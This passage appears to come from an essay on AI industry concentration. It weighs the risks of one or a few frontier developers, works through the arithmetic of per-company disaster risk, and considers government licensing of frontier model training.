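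Concentrated power is dangerous even if nothing malfunctions. Mills reports that people in the industry are debating whether to stop releasing the most capable models and use them only internally. If one company did this with no close competitor, its managers alone would decide what to do with a system that outperformed everyone else's in science, hacking and business. At Anthropic, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. If several companies had similar models, they could at least limit what any one of them did to the others.

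Adding companies reduces the danger of a single point of failure only if they don't all depend on the same chips, clouds and methods. It also makes a global disaster more likely if any one company could cause it. If each company has an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing such a disaster, the yearly risk is about 3 percent with three companies and 7.7 percent with eight. Competition would have to cut each company's risk to less than 0.4 percent for eight companies to be safer than three. A second supplier offers protection against an outage, a price rise or an abuse of political power, but not against this kind of disaster.

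A government could therefore treat the training of the most powerful models differently from the sale of AI services. It could license a few developers, limit how fast they develop models and require them to sell access on equal terms, so that many companies could still compete for customers. The OECD warns that developers could otherwise favour large established firms by choosing who gets their best models. This would keep some of the benefits of customer choice in dealing with everyday faults. But the few licensed developers would still have great influence over their regulator, and the government that licensed them would gain power too.
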